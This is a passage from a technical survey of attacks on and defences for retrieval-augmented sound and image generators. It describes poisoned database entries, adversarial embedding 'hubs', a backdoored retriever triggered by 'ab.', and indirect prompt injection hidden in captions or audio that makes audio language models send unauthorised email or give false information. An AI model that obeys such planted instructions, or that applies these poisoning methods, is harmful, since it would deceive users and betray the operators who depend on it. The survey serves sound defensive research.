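The strongest attacks need a copy of the retriever's model, because the attacker has to calculate how each change affects the embedding. Wen and colleagues' caption attack required no access to the model. Getting a copy is realistic in many cases, though, because the research systems use public encoders. An attacker who knows that a generator searches with a particular version of CLAP can download the same version.

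If the attacker has to guess which model the system uses, the chance of success depends on how similar the guessed model is to the real one. All the evidence on this comes from images. Zhang, Jha and colleagues altered pictures to fool one model and tried them on others. Between 88% and 100% of the attacks also worked on models with closely related designs, but only 0% or 1% worked on models with unlike designs. Optimising one picture against two different public models largely overcame this limit, with success rates of 100% on ImageBind and 90% on a partly trained version of AudioCLIP.

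Hubs transferred less reliably between models. Zhang, Suya and colleagues made each hub using three models and tested it on a fourth. The hub ranked first for 76% to 77% of requests when one of the three was closely related to the fourth and had the same core design. On the other two target models, one of which was AudioCLIP, it ranked first for at most 0.2% of requests.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues got results between the two extremes. Ordinary illusions carried over to other models in 25% to 35% of cases, and their improved version did so in 31% to 44%. Whether the models were related made little difference. They set a smaller limit on the change, which may explain part of the disagreement. For now, it isn't safe to assume either that an attack on one version of CLAP will work on another or that it will fail.

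An attacker with no copy of any similar model can send altered files to an embedding service and keep the changes that raise the similarity. Zhang, Jha and colleagues succeeded with this method on 30% of pictures against Titan, a commercial embedding model from Amazon, at an average cost of $1.26 per picture. Starting from pictures optimised on public models raised the success rate to 42% and lowered the cost to $1.08. Hubs were much harder to make this way. After 100,000 attempts, they ranked first for only 1% to 5% of requests, though they ranked in the top ten for 15% to 23%.

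The attacker also needs a fair idea of what people ask for. In the audio test, the 100 sample requests and the requests the hub had to match were all AudioCaps captions. Zhang, Suya and colleagues examined the effect of a mismatch using picture search. A hub made from captions of the same kind as the requests came first for 85% of requests, compared with 36% for one made from video captions and 11% for one made from AudioCaps captions.

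This could be a serious obstacle for music, because users' requests read so differently from public captions that a hub made from MusicCaps might not be retrieved for them. An attacker would do better to write sample requests in the style of real users or concentrate on one theme. When the researchers grouped captions by theme and made a hub for each group, the hub came first for 97% of picture requests in its group, even though the sample captions came from AudioCaps.

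### What planted images do to image generators

An attack succeeds only if the tampered recording enters the top-k and then influences the generator's output. Three experiments test this second step for images.

In the simplest test, Zhang, Jha and colleagues used BindDiffusion, which generates a picture from an ImageBind embedding. They altered ordinary pictures so that their embeddings matched the wrong label, then passed those embeddings to the generator. A classifier recognised the attacker's target in 64% of the results. When the pictures were unaltered, it recognised the genuine subject in 42%.

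Steering the generator required a closer match to the target than fooling a classifier, which picks the closest label much as a search picks the closest file. An attack without access to the model's internals reached a similarity of 0.26 to the target. This fooled the classifier 98% of the time, but almost none of the generated pictures showed the target. With more attempts, the similarity rose to 0.37, and 38% of the generated pictures showed the target. An altered file can therefore be close enough to be retrieved but not close enough to control the output.

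#### Tampering with the retriever

In *Retrievals Can Be Detrimental*, Fang, Sui and colleagues (2025) tamper with the retriever itself. Their attack, BadRDM, targets image generators that look up pictures before they generate. The attacker publishes a database with a matching retriever, and the victim installs both. The retriever works normally unless the prompt contains a secret trigger, in this case "ab." at the start, which makes it return pictures the attacker chose.

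To build the trigger into the retriever, the researchers use the same kind of contrastive training that produces such models in the first place. For a text t′ that contains the trigger, they minimise

−log [ S(e, t′) / (S(e, t′) + Σⱼ S(vⱼ, t′)) ], with S(a, b) = exp(cos(a, b) / τ).

Here e is the average embedding of the attacker's target pictures, the vⱼ are embeddings of other pictures, and τ controls how sharply the formula separates near embeddings from far ones. Minimising it pulls texts that contain the trigger towards the target pictures and away from the others. A second term keeps ordinary texts close to their own pictures, so normal searches still work. The researchers retrain only the text encoder.

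The researchers added four pictures per target to a database of 20 million, and the generator retrieved four pictures for each request. When a prompt contained the trigger, 96% of the generated pictures matched the attacker's target. In a second task, where the target was a certain type of object, the rate was 91%. Image quality for ordinary prompts did not drop, so routine use would not have exposed the attack.

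In that second task, the four targets were genuine pictures already in the database, and the tampered retriever returned them at the wrong time. The attacker added no pictures, so checking every entry would not have stopped the attack. Retraining the retriever on clean data lowered the success rate for the first task only from 96% to 81%. A filter for suspicious prompts lowered it to 40%.

The method should carry over to CLAP fairly directly, because CLAP also uses a separate text encoder and contrastive training. This is an inference, since Fang, Sui and colleagues tested only images. The main limitation is the trigger, because hardly anyone types "ab." before a request for music. The attacker would have to trick people into using it or choose a phrase they already use, such as "for studying". An operator can avoid the problem by downloading the retriever from its original developers and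 checking that the file is unchanged.

#### Planting images without touching the retriever

*Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* (Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes JOB, an attack that leaves the retriever and generator unchanged. The attacker plants four pictures per target in a knowledge base of 50,000. A program then searches for a five-word trigger phrase. It adds candidate phrases to ordinary requests, observes what the system retrieves and generates, and favours phrases that bring up the planted pictures, produce the target and read naturally.

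The resulting phrases look harmless. Adding "with vivid orange black stripes" to requests for a beer bottle or a bullet train produced tigers, and adding "centered by a glowing mountain" produced volcanoes. But these phrases partly describe the target, so some of the effect may come from the words rather than the planted pictures. As with BadRDM, the attack has no effect unless the request contains the phrase.

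Lyu and colleagues also used 20 picture captions as targets and compared the two attacks on two versions of the same generator.

| Attack | Retrieval success | Generation success |
|---|---|---|
| BadRDM | 70% and 70% | 38% and 40% |
| JOB | 74% and 78% | 53% and 57% |

The generation rate appears to count only requests for which retrieval had succeeded. If so, JOB succeeded at both retrieval and generation for about 39% to 45% of requests. BadRDM did much worse here than in Fang, Sui and colleagues' own test, but the two tests used different databases and target prompts.

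Lyu and colleagues attribute such failures to a conflict between the retrieved pictures and the user's prompt. If the prompt asks for a dog and the retrieved pictures show a cat, the generator may follow the prompt. JOB reduces the conflict by also changing the prompt, but someone who can only upload recordings cannot do this.

JOB worked best when the generator retrieved four pictures, the same number as were planted. It became less effective when the generator retrieved many more, because irrelevant pictures diluted the planted ones. In Wen and colleagues' music experiment, however, five planted captions had as much effect when the generator retrieved ten captions as when it retrieved five.

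### What would a sound generator do with the clip?

For sound, we have to infer the answer from the systems' designs. The most important question is whether the generator and the retriever use the same encoder to process the recording.

The systems built by Yuan and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues use CLAP to search for recordings and a different encoder to convert the retrieved recordings for the generator. Suppose an attacker alters the recording of the barking dog until CLAP places it near "a classical concert". The alteration is tailored to CLAP, and the image tests suggest that it may have little effect on an encoder unlike CLAP. In that case, the generator would still receive a fairly accurate description of a barking dog.

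Weak transfer between encoders is usually an obstacle for attackers, but here it would help them by leaving the payload intact. The payload is the ordinary sound of the recording, and the alteration is the anchor that gets the clip retrieved. The attacker can pick any recording whose sound they want to spread, such as a dark drone or an advertising jingle, and only has to fool CLAP. The second encoder might still pick up the added noise, which could make the output hissy.

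It is unclear whether the generator would reproduce the barking. Yang and colleagues' system uses the request to decide what to take from each clip, so it might largely ignore barking when the user wants a concert. A single hub would also supply only one of several clips, while the image attacks aimed to fill all four places. However, Yang and colleagues' generator seems to have learned in training to rely on what it retrieves.

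Wen and colleagues reduced the conflict in their captions, and an attacker could do the same with audio by choosing a payload that resembles the request, such as a dark drone for sleep music. The generator would then be less likely to ignore the payload.

Zhao and colleagues' system retrieves a recording only to repair a missing sound, but it may be the most exposed once it starts a search. A hub ranked first would not have to compete with other retrieved clips, and an attacker can guess the system's short queries more easily than full requests.

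For Yuan and colleagues' system, which finds recordings by their captions, hubs are an unnecessarily difficult way in, because a suitable caption is enough.

#### If search and generation share an encoder

A generator like AudioLDM, which Yuan and colleagues extended, could presumably also take the CLAP embedding of a retrieved recording directly as input. *Listen through the Sound* (2025) notes that AudioLDM learned from CLAP embeddings of audio and then used embeddings of text in their place.

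In that case, a simple attack could defeat itself. The altered dog recording gets retrieved because its embedding resembles that of a classical concert, and the generator would receive this same embedding. It would probably produce something like a concert, which is what the user asked for. The barking would have little influence because the alteration has hidden it from CLAP.

A more careful attacker could try to make one embedding serve both purposes. If the request and the attacker's target point in unrelated directions, an embedding with similarity a to the request and b to the target must satisfy

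a² + b² ≤ 1.

Genuine pairs in CLAP have a similarity of about 0.4, so a = 0.45 might be enough to get the clip retrieved, while still allowing b to be as high as 0.89. In the ImageBind test, a similarity of 0.37 to the target was enough to steer 38% of the generated pictures. These figures come from different models, so they show only that the geometry allows such an attack. A real recording might not reach the required embedding within a small ε.

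An attacker might also want to fool two encoders at once, for example by making both CLAP and the generator encode a harmless-sounding clip as something else. This would mean adding a second goal to the optimisation. *One Pic Is All It Takes* (Shereen et al., 2026) describes an attack that pursues several goals with a single image, in systems that retrieve pictures of documents and have a language model answer questions about them. The image could be retrieved and also change the answer, either for chosen questions or for any question. The version meant for any question failed when the attacker had no access to the models.

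## What else can an untrusted entry do?

An untrusted entry's caption or recording could carry hidden instructions for a language model, and the generator could copy the recording into a customer's track. An attacker could also learn what a private catalogue contains by making repeated requests as a user, without planting an entry. Researchers have demonstrated all three problems in related systems, but as of December 2026, no one appears to have published a demonstration of any of them in a music or sound generator that uses retrieval.

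### Hidden instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on in one stream of input, and it can confuse the two. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model is only supposed to read, such as a web page. The victim's own system fetches the material, so the attacker never contacts the model. The fake moderation tip that a Freesound user addressed to ChatGPT was a harmless example.

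In a music generator, the obvious target is a language model that rewrites the user's prompt using retrieved captions. An ordinary poisoned caption can only offer the model musical details, but one containing an instruction could tell it to discard the request or to name the same artist in every prompt. Wen and colleagues did not test this, since their planted captions described sounds and contained no commands. In the system by Ding and colleagues, people chose the terms themselves and were unlikely to pick a command, a safeguard that an automatic rewriter lacks.

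Commands in an entry probably won't work on the generator itself. *ImageAuditor* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that requests such as "please describe the retrieved images" largely fail on image generators, because their developers did not train them to follow instructions. The same should be true of MusicGen.

No one seems to have measured how often models follow commands hidden in music captions. The nearest result is for text. In *Beyond Text*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added short commands to their own requests, telling a model to reveal what it had retrieved. With a database of handwritten pages, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash repeated more than 80% of the words on the retrieved page in 499 of 500 attempts. When the researchers varied the command, replacing it with a lone full stop worked worst. Models therefore readily follow a command next to retrieved material. But here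 the command came from the user, whom the model is meant to obey, so commands planted in captions could succeed much less often.

The evidence for recordings is more direct. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings so that audio language models would follow the attacker instead of the user. They tested 13 models with user requests they had not used to develop the attack. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% for misbehaviour such as refusing a task, giving false information or sending an unauthorised email. One model was much harder to hijack, with rates between 15% and 42%.

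The alteration resembles slight reverberation, and the researchers consider music an ideal cover because it usually contains some reverberation already. They needed a copy of a model to make the files, but the files also worked on three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, with success rates between 14% and 98%. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (2025) examines a cruder method, in which someone speaks the instruction in the background or over the user's voice.

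Not every generator with an audio language model is vulnerable to this. In the feedback design by Zhao and colleagues, the audio language model checks only the first clip, which is made before any retrieval, so a planted recording never reaches it. If a system also checked the repaired clip, the hidden signal would first have to survive the generator, which seems unlikely for such a finely tuned alteration.

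An operator who uses an audio language model to caption or screen uploads is probably more exposed, because the model processes the uploaded audio directly. An instruction hidden in the audio might make the model write whatever caption the attacker wants. No one appears to have tested this either.

### Copying from the training data

Generators can reproduce recordings from their training data even when they retrieve nothing. On 31 July 2026, a Munich court largely ruled in favour of GEMA, a German society that collects royalties, in its case against Suno over six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, relatively simple prompts were enough to make the model reproduce the songs. CMS, another law firm, reports that the court found both storing the songs in the model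 and giving them to users to be infringements. The judgment was not yet final in October 2026.

Modrzejewski and colleagues point out that few developers measure how much their models copy. Most figures therefore come from outside researchers. *Bob's Confetti* (2025) summarises earlier findings that MusicGen reproduced exact or near-exact fragments when prompted with samples from its training data, and that inaudible watermarks in training recordings reappeared in a model's output.

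Messina, Ronchini and colleagues (*Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance*, 2025) tried to prevent copying in Stable Audio Open, an open model trained mainly on sounds from Freesound and the Free Music Archive. They prompted the model with the captions of 60 training clips it had likely memorised. As the model generated each clip, their method looked for the closest training clip and steered the output away from it if the two became too similar.

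Steering lowered the average CLAP similarity to the training audio from 0.69 to 0.40. However, similarity to the prompt also fell, from 0.32 to 0.14, so the output may have lost much of what the user asked for. The CLAP scores also likely overstate the method's effect, because the method used CLAP to decide when to steer. With a different embedding, similarity to the training audio fell only from 0.95 to 0.89.

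### Copying from a retrieved clip

A generator can copy a recording it hasn't memorised if a retriever supplies the recording along with the request. Suppose someone uploads a commercial song to a public library as "upbeat pop loop" and an operator collects it for the knowledge base. The generator could then put a recognisable part of the song in a customer's track, and the customer would have no reason to suspect it.

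Designs that add only words to the prompt cannot copy a recording this way, but designs that feed retrieved sound to the model might. Yang and colleagues convert each retrieved clip with the encoder of an audio codec, which is meant to preserve enough detail to rebuild the sound. During training, they excluded the target recording from the search, so an exact copy of a retrieved clip was never the right answer. This should discourage copying, but they did not check the output for copies.

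Image generators do copy what they retrieve. In *DP-RDM*, Lebensold, Sanjabi and colleagues (2024) gave a generator a database of blank images and one watermarked picture of the Eiffel Tower. The watermark was still visible in the output when the generator retrieved six images at once. This was a worst case, since the blank images contained nothing else for the generator to copy. *CPR* (2024) also describes such generators as prone to copying from the examples they retrieve.

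Lebensold and colleagues address this by limiting how much any one entry can contribute. Their system averages the embeddings of the k retrieved images and adds random noise. Each embedding has length 1, so replacing one image moves the average by at most 2/k. With k = 18, that is about 0.11, which enough noise can hide. The same limit would weaken a single poisoned entry, though an attacker could plant several. For sound, averaging might blur the rare details that made retrieval worthwhile.

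*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on music. It examines MixAudio, a music generator from the researchers' own company that produces separate instrument parts and takes recordings as input instead of text. The user supplies a short excerpt to imitate and, optionally, existing parts of the track as accompaniment. The researchers mention that a search could select these recordings from a text request, which would make MixAudio a retrieval-based generator.

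The supplied recordings shaped the output. When the researchers replaced the excerpt, the new part's similarity in timbre to the original excerpt fell from 0.92 to 0.64, while its similarity to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89.

They then compared 994 generated parts with the training data. Four search tools flagged 171 possible copies, and three of the researchers listened to them and confirmed 32. In 31 of these, the training data contained a second copy of the recording that had supplied the excerpt, so the researchers could not tell by listening whether the match came from the excerpt or from the model's memory.

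In the remaining case, the generator copied a training recording that nobody had supplied. It did so in all eight repeats with the same inputs, but in none of eight after the researchers removed the accompaniment. A supplied recording can therefore trigger a copy of a different recording from the training data. If this happened in a retrieval-based generator, an operator could not rule out a role for retrieval just because the copied song was missing from the retrieved entries.

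CLAP found only one of the 32 copies. The company's own tool, which recognises different versions of the same composition, found 29. An operator who used CLAP both to retrieve recordings and to check for copies would miss almost all of them. There may be more than 32 copies, because the researchers listened only to flagged parts and did not include drums or bass.

### What can repeated requests reveal?

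A company might fill its knowledge base with unreleased or licensed recordings and assume that customers will only hear new music. An attacker could try to extract these recordings, or test whether the knowledge base contains a particular one.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested extraction on speech assistants that retrieve recordings with CLAP. They sent 500 requests, each made up of random words, which brought up varied entries, and a command to repeat the retrieved speech. The assistant retrieved one recording per request. MiniCPM-o 2.6 answered with sound and Gemini 2.0 Flash with text.

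| | Medical recordings | General speech |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings in the database | 33,079 | 50,870 |
| Different recordings retrieved | 211 | 177 |
| Reproduced as sound, judged by pitch content | 207 | 146 |
| Reproduced as sound, judged by an AI model | 84 | 154 |
| Most words repeated as text | 183 | 170 |

Most of the retrieved recordings leaked in some form, but the two judgements of the medical sound recordings differ too much to give a reliable rate. The 500 requests retrieved less than 1% of either database because many returned the same entries, so copying a whole catalogue this way would take a great many requests.

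Music generators do not follow commands to repeat a recording, so a better model for them is the membership test that Zhang, Yu and colleagues developed for image generators, which tries to determine whether a given item is in a database. The tester describes a picture in detail, adds a short text string optimised to make the retriever select that picture, and measures how closely the output resembles it.

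Let ρ be the probability that the request retrieves the picture if it is in the database. The similarity scores for pictures in the database then have the distribution

F₁ = ρ F_hit + (1 − ρ) F_miss,

where F_hit is the distribution when the system retrieves the picture and F_miss is the distribution when it does not. A picture outside the database can only produce a miss, so F₀ = F_miss. The difference is

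F₁ − F₀ = ρ (F_hit − F_miss).

The test therefore works only if the system reliably retrieves the picture and the generator copies from it. As a hypothetical example, if the system retrieves a picture in the database 90% of the time, and each retrieval raises similarity by 0.20 on average, pictures in the database score 0.18 higher on average. If the generator copies nothing recognisable, the test fails however often the system retrieves the picture.

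In a database of 259,057 pictures, the optimised requests retrieved the right picture 90% to 96% of the time, compared with 33% to 53% for a plain caption. With four requests per picture, the test scored a randomly chosen picture from the database higher than one from outside it 87% to 91% of the time (guessing would give 50%). This rate fell to about 75% when the tester could not access the retriever's embedding model.

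A test for sound would be harder than one for images. The image generators retrieved one picture at a time, while most of the sound generators described earlier combine several recordings, which would make each one harder to detect. Many recordings of rain or drum loops also sound alike, so a close match is weak evidence of copying. The tester would need a better measure of copying than CLAP. A distinctive recording of a rare sound would probably be the easiest to detect, because few other entries would be similar. If the generator uses only captions, it cannot leak the recordings themselves.

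Zhang, Yu and colleagues present their test as a way for copyright owners to check whether a company is using their work. A musician could use an audio version the same way, and a competitor could use it to map a private catalogue.

### When musicians alter their own recordings

Some altered recordings come from their rightful owners. HarmonyCloak, a tool for instrumental music, adds noise that people are not supposed to hear, to stop AI models from learning a musician's style. According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), it looks for a small change δ that minimises

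−log ∏ₜ f_θ(xₜ | xₜ₋₁ + δₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₚ + δₜ₋ₚ).

Here f_θ is the probability that a model assigns to the next value in the music, xₜ, given the p altered values before it. The expression measures the model's error, which training normally reduces. HarmonyCloak brings the error close to zero in advance, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from the recording. New Atlas reports that the noise differs for every song and can target one model or a range of models.

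Retrieval involves no training, so HarmonyCloak's noise would probably not stop a retriever from finding a recording and passing it to the generator. The noise is not designed to change the recording's CLAP embedding, and the image experiments suggest that an alteration made for one model often has little effect on an unrelated one. The noise could still help if the operator also trained a model on the same collection. There appears to be no published test of HarmonyCloak's effect on retrieval.

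MusicShield, a similar tool, is designed to prevent editing and remixing as well as training. It is more relevant here because a generator that uses a retrieved recording does something similar to remixing it. But the protection would have to work against the generator's encoder, and MusicShield's description does not mention retrieval. To keep a recording out of the search results altogether, a musician would need to alter it differently, so that its embedding moves away from likely requests.

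An operator who notices an unusual alteration may not be able to tell whether a musician or an attacker made it. Either way, the operator has good reason to leave the recording out.

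## Can entries be vetted before they are admitted?

Vetting can keep out careless and mismatched entries, but a well-made poisoned entry could pass the automatic checks that builders of audio datasets commonly use. Wen and colleagues recommend stronger controls on what enters the knowledge base but did not test any. Most of the evidence comes from researchers removing accidental mistakes from their datasets. Their filters would probably do worse against an attacker, who can run them first and submit only the entries that pass.

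### Word filters and duplicates

The simplest check is a list of forbidden words. Gonzales and Rudzicz drop phrases such as "low quality" and "amateur recording" to get better-sounding music. In *ETTA*, Lee, Kong and colleagues (2024) used words such as "noisy" and "unknown sounds" to find poor recordings before training a text-to-audio model. An operator worried about attacks could add words such as "horror" and "scary".

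Wen and colleagues' captions would probably get past such a list, because the language model that wrote them had instructions to avoid such words. The operator could instead block words that describe sounds, such as "drone" and "rumble", but these appear in only two of the five captions published for the sleep request, and blocking them would also remove a lot of legitimate ambient music. An attacker could also avoid the block by writing "low sustained tone" instead.

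Removing duplicates is also routine. Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *LAION-Audio-XL*, started with 1.48 billion clips and removed 151.1 million whose duration and sound data matched another clip exactly, 1.2 million with matching acoustic fingerprints (which tolerate small changes), and 18.2 million with nearly the same embedding.

Using audio fingerprints to remove duplicate recordings would stop an attacker from planting one recording under five captions. It might also catch some adversarial illusions, which are slightly altered recordings that match the wrong text. An illusion still sounds like the original, so the two should have similar fingerprints. The check would work only if the original were already in the collection and the operator kept the older copy. This use is untested, and an attacker could evade it by altering an unpublished recording. Searching for duplicate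 captions would achieve little, because Wen and colleagues told the language model to vary the five captions and avoid repeating sentence patterns.

### Does the caption read like an honest one?

A fluency test measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The usual measure is perplexity,

exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ),

where n is the number of words and p is the probability that the model gives each word after seeing the earlier ones. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity, while strings of unrelated words have high perplexity. The test should therefore catch captions that an attacker has padded with odd strings to fool the retriever. It is much less likely to catch captions that a language model wrote, like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

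Their published captions are lists of fragments, such as "no percussion, long decay", while MusicCaps captions are mostly full sentences. A test tuned to MusicCaps might detect the difference, but the attacker can read MusicCaps too and ask for captions in its style.

An operator could also have a language model check each caption for suspicious content, but most of the sleep captions contain little that it would flag. Comparing each caption's stated use with the sounds it describes would be more useful, but the most ominous sleep caption states no use.

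The model could instead delete every stated use, such as "for sleep", from captions. This would remove the anchors, the parts of planted captions meant to get them retrieved. But legitimate captions also need these words when users ask for "music for studying", and acoustic words such as "slow" may still be enough to get a planted caption retrieved. A language model that reads untrusted captions could also follow instructions hidden in them.

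### Does the caption match the recording?

Many dataset builders use CLAP to check whether a caption fits its recording. They keep a pair only if

cos(f(x), g(c)) ≥ τ,

where f(x) is the embedding of the recording, g(c) is the embedding of the caption and τ is a threshold.

There is no agreed threshold. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *FusionAudio-1.2M*, chose 0.08, and *Taming Data and Transformers for Audio Generation* (2024) describes a dataset of 47 million pairs that uses a threshold of 0.1. Lee and colleagues used 0.45 and regarded anything below 0.3 as a weak match.

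Strict thresholds exclude many entries. In *Improving Text-To-Audio Models with Synthetic Captions*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2024) had an audio language model write 20 captions for each clip in AudioSet's large training set. They kept at most three captions per clip, all of which had to meet a threshold.

| Threshold | Recordings left | Share of those left at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 331,421 | 100% |
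| 0.40 | 188,537 | 57% |
| 0.45 | 91,923 | 28% |
| 0.50 | 37,220 | 11% |

AudioSet has about two million clips, so even the loosest of these thresholds left only about one clip in six with a caption. Generators trained on these captions did best with a threshold of 0.45 for general sounds and 0.35 for music, although the differences for music were small.

Other datasets lost similar amounts. When Lee and colleagues applied their threshold of 0.45 to an existing dataset, it rejected over 90% of the captions. *Towards Expressive and Faithful Audio-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports losing nearly 40% of its data with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.3. It applied the 0.4 threshold to captions from FusionAudio, which had already passed Chen, Xie and colleagues' threshold of 0.08.

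Many of the rejected captions were probably fine. Genuine AudioCaps pairs average only about 0.4, so a threshold of 0.4 would reject roughly half of them.

Chen, Xie and colleagues compared their threshold with human judgement. Annotators checked 300 machine-written captions and found notable inventions in 7% of them, or 21. The threshold rejected 7.3% and agreed with the annotators in 88.3% of cases. If both figures refer to the same 300 captions, the threshold rejected 22 and disagreed with the annotators on 35, which implies that it caught only 4 of the 21 bad captions and rejected 18 good ones. Accepting every caption would have matched the annotators' judgement 93% of the time.

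Takano and colleagues' comparison of CLAP with listeners' ratings may help explain this. The rank correlation was only 0.20 for natural recordings and 0.07 for those with poorly fitting captions, which are the cases a filter most needs to get right. After the researchers fine-tuned CLAP on fewer than 2,000 rated pairs, the correlations rose to 0.36 and 0.29. An operator could improve the check with fairly little rated data, but it would still be unreliable.

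CLAP is better at detecting that a caption names the wrong thing. *BRACE* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to replace one noun in each caption, for example "woman" with "man", and tested whether other models could identify the original. Four versions of CLAP scored 81 to 86 out of 100, and GPT-4o Audio, an audio language model from OpenAI, scored 96. When both captions were ordinary and people had picked the better one, the best CLAP method scored 70 and the best audio language model scored 63. Vetting is probably harder still, because the operator has only one caption per recording and cannot compare it with a better one.

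An agreement check is still worth having, because it should catch the crudest mismatches, such as a harmful recording with an unrelated caption.

### Planted entries that match

An attacker can also avoid a mismatch between sound and caption. For the sleep request, they could attach a recording of a low drone to the caption "Slow simple sleep tones, continuous low tone bed". The description of the sound would be accurate, so CLAP should give the pair a good score. The stated use could still be false, because the drone might keep people awake, and CLAP cannot check that by comparing sound with text. The attacker could easily produce the recording by feeding the caption to a music generator, making a hundred clips and submitting the one with the highest CLAP score.

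Illusions can pass even more easily. Those that Zhang, Jha and colleagues made for ImageBind had an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.21 for genuine pairs, so any threshold low enough to keep most genuine pairs would also admit the illusions.

The operator could also reject suspiciously high scores. Genuine scores had a standard deviation of 0.11, so the attack's score of 0.86 is about six standard deviations above their average. However, the attacker can use a weaker alteration. When the alteration was limited to a bound of 0.01, the attack's average score was 0.33, which would be normal for a genuine pair, and nearly half of the attacks still succeeded.

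Checking entries with a different encoder from the one used for search might work better, since an alteration made for one encoder often fails on another. The operator should keep the choice of the second encoder secret, or an attacker could optimise against both.

*AudioSetCaps* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the label that AudioSet's annotators gave each recording as the benchmark, rather than a fixed threshold. If a machine-written caption has lower CLAP similarity to the recording than the label does, a language model writes a new caption. This is fairer to unusual sounds that score poorly with any text. But a stranger's upload has no trusted label, and an illusion would probably pass this check too, since the alteration that raises the caption's score is likely to lower the label's.

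### Writing new captions from the sound

An operator can discard the supplied caption and have an audio language model write a new one. This removes everything the attacker wrote, including false claims about use, misleading keyword lists and commands hidden in the text. It also works at a large scale, as Wijngaard and colleagues used two models to write a short and a long caption for each of 471 million recordings.

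For security, the model should receive only the sound. When captioning a recording, Wijngaard and colleagues also use the text that surrounded it on its original website, which would again let a stranger's words influence the caption. Even with sound alone, an attacker could try to hide instructions in the recording.

Replacing a submitted caption with one written by a model does not remove the recording's influence. A model that accurately describes a dark drone will mention low, sustained tones, so the new caption may share much of the attacker's preferred wording. That caption may also rank high when a user requests music for sleep, even if it doesn't contain the words "for sleep". Re-captioning therefore forces the attacker to supply a recording that will produce the desired caption, but such a recording is easy to make with a music generator.

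The new captions also contain mistakes. *AudioCapBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google and found music the hardest kind of audio to describe. A separate language model scored the music captions against those in MusicCaps, and the best system, Gemini 3 Pro, got 5.68 out of 10. Across all kinds of audio, Gemini 3 Pro covered more of the reference captions than GPT-4o Audio but also invented more. Newer models may do better. The scores may also be too low, because human captions leave out many true details, which the scoring model could mistake for inventions.

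Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Music Hallucination in Audio-Language Models* by counting a statement as false only if other evidence contradicts it. Even so, all nine models they tested made mistakes about vocals. Conventional audio software can check some statements, but it also makes mistakes. In their comparison, a voice detector agreed with music experts in 92% of clear cases, a key detector in 79% of the cases where it was confident, and a tempo tracker in 73%.

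*MusTBench* (2026) describes a cautious way to use such tools. A classifier estimates the probability that a key named in a machine-written caption is correct, and the key is removed only if that probability is below 0.1.

Human captions are an imperfect standard. Clotho, a dataset of about 4,981 sounds from Freesound, has captions by five people for each sound. According to *Noise-Aware In-Context Learning for Hallucination Mitigation in ALLMs* (2026), the five captions broadly agreed on the events for only 3,164 of the sounds. The paper then removed details that the caption writers had inferred rather than heard. "For sleep" would fail this test, because listeners can't hear what a sound is used for.

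Re-captioning may also make search worse. *Robust Audio-Text Retrieval via Cross-Modal Attention and Hybrid Loss* (2026) reports that searching machine-written captions was substantially less accurate than using its own retrieval model, even though the captions had passed a CLAP threshold of 0.35. For music, the loss could be greatest for requests that say only what the music is for, since the new captions would mostly describe sounds.

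### Compressing the recordings

Illusions rely on small, precise changes, which an operator could disrupt by compressing every recording before computing its embedding. Zhang, Jha and colleagues tested this on images with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. They then adapted the attack by adding an approximation of JPEG, T, to the optimisation. The attacker now maximises

cos(f(T(x + δ)), g(y)),

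where δ is the change to image x and y is the target text. This favours changes that survive compression.

| Success rate | ImageBind | AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, no compression | 100% | 100% |
| Original attack, after JPEG | 5% | 27% |
| Adapted attack, after JPEG | 88% | 94% |
| Adapted attack, no compression | 72% | 98% |

Compression still weakened the attack. On ImageBind, the adapted images averaged a similarity of 0.40 to the target after compression, while the original attack reached 0.77 without compression. Genuine pairs averaged 0.29, but in a large database with some very close genuine matches, a planted item with a similarity of 0.40 might not rank first.

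The researchers also compared each image with blurred, rotated, recoloured and otherwise changed copies of itself. On ImageBind, the average similarity between an image and its copies was 0.88 for ordinary images, 0.37 for adversarially altered images and 0.78 for those adapted to JPEG. Zhang, Jha and colleagues consider the check defeated because the values overlap. That may be too pessimistic for AudioCLIP, where the averages were further apart, at 0.89 for ordinary images and 0.68 for adapted ones. But an attacker could also optimise images to withstand blurring and the other changes.

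The closest equivalent for sound is MP3 compression, which discards parts of a recording that people are unlikely to hear. Resampling the recording or passing it through a neural codec might have a similar effect. No one appears to have published a test of these methods against illusions in audio search. The image results suggest they would stop an unprepared attacker but not one who expects them. YouTube compresses uploads, so an illusion that spreads through YouTube already has to survive some compression.

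Another option is to train the encoder to ignore small changes, but Zhang, Jha and colleagues expect this to make the encoder considerably less accurate. None of these methods would affect an ordinary recording of a drone.

### Where did the entry come from?

Because an attacker can satisfy the checks on content, the operator also needs to know who supplied an entry and whether it has changed since. Keeping a fixed copy of every recording prevents anyone from changing the sound behind a link and keeps recordings from being lost. Liu, Liu and colleagues sampled 500 MusicCaps clips but could use only 440, because the others were no longer available on YouTube. But licences can make copies difficult to share. Wijngaard and colleagues release recordings only where the licence allows it, and provide links for the audio they crawled themselves.

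If a recording has to be linked rather than stored, the operator can detect changes by keeping a hash of the reviewed file and comparing it with the hash of each new download. The hash should cover both the recording and the caption, or someone could rewrite the caption after the review. It should also come from a modern function such as SHA-256. Wijngaard and colleagues used an older function, MD5, to find duplicates. MD5 is fine for that purpose but not for this one, because an attacker can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, submit one for review and later replace it with the other.

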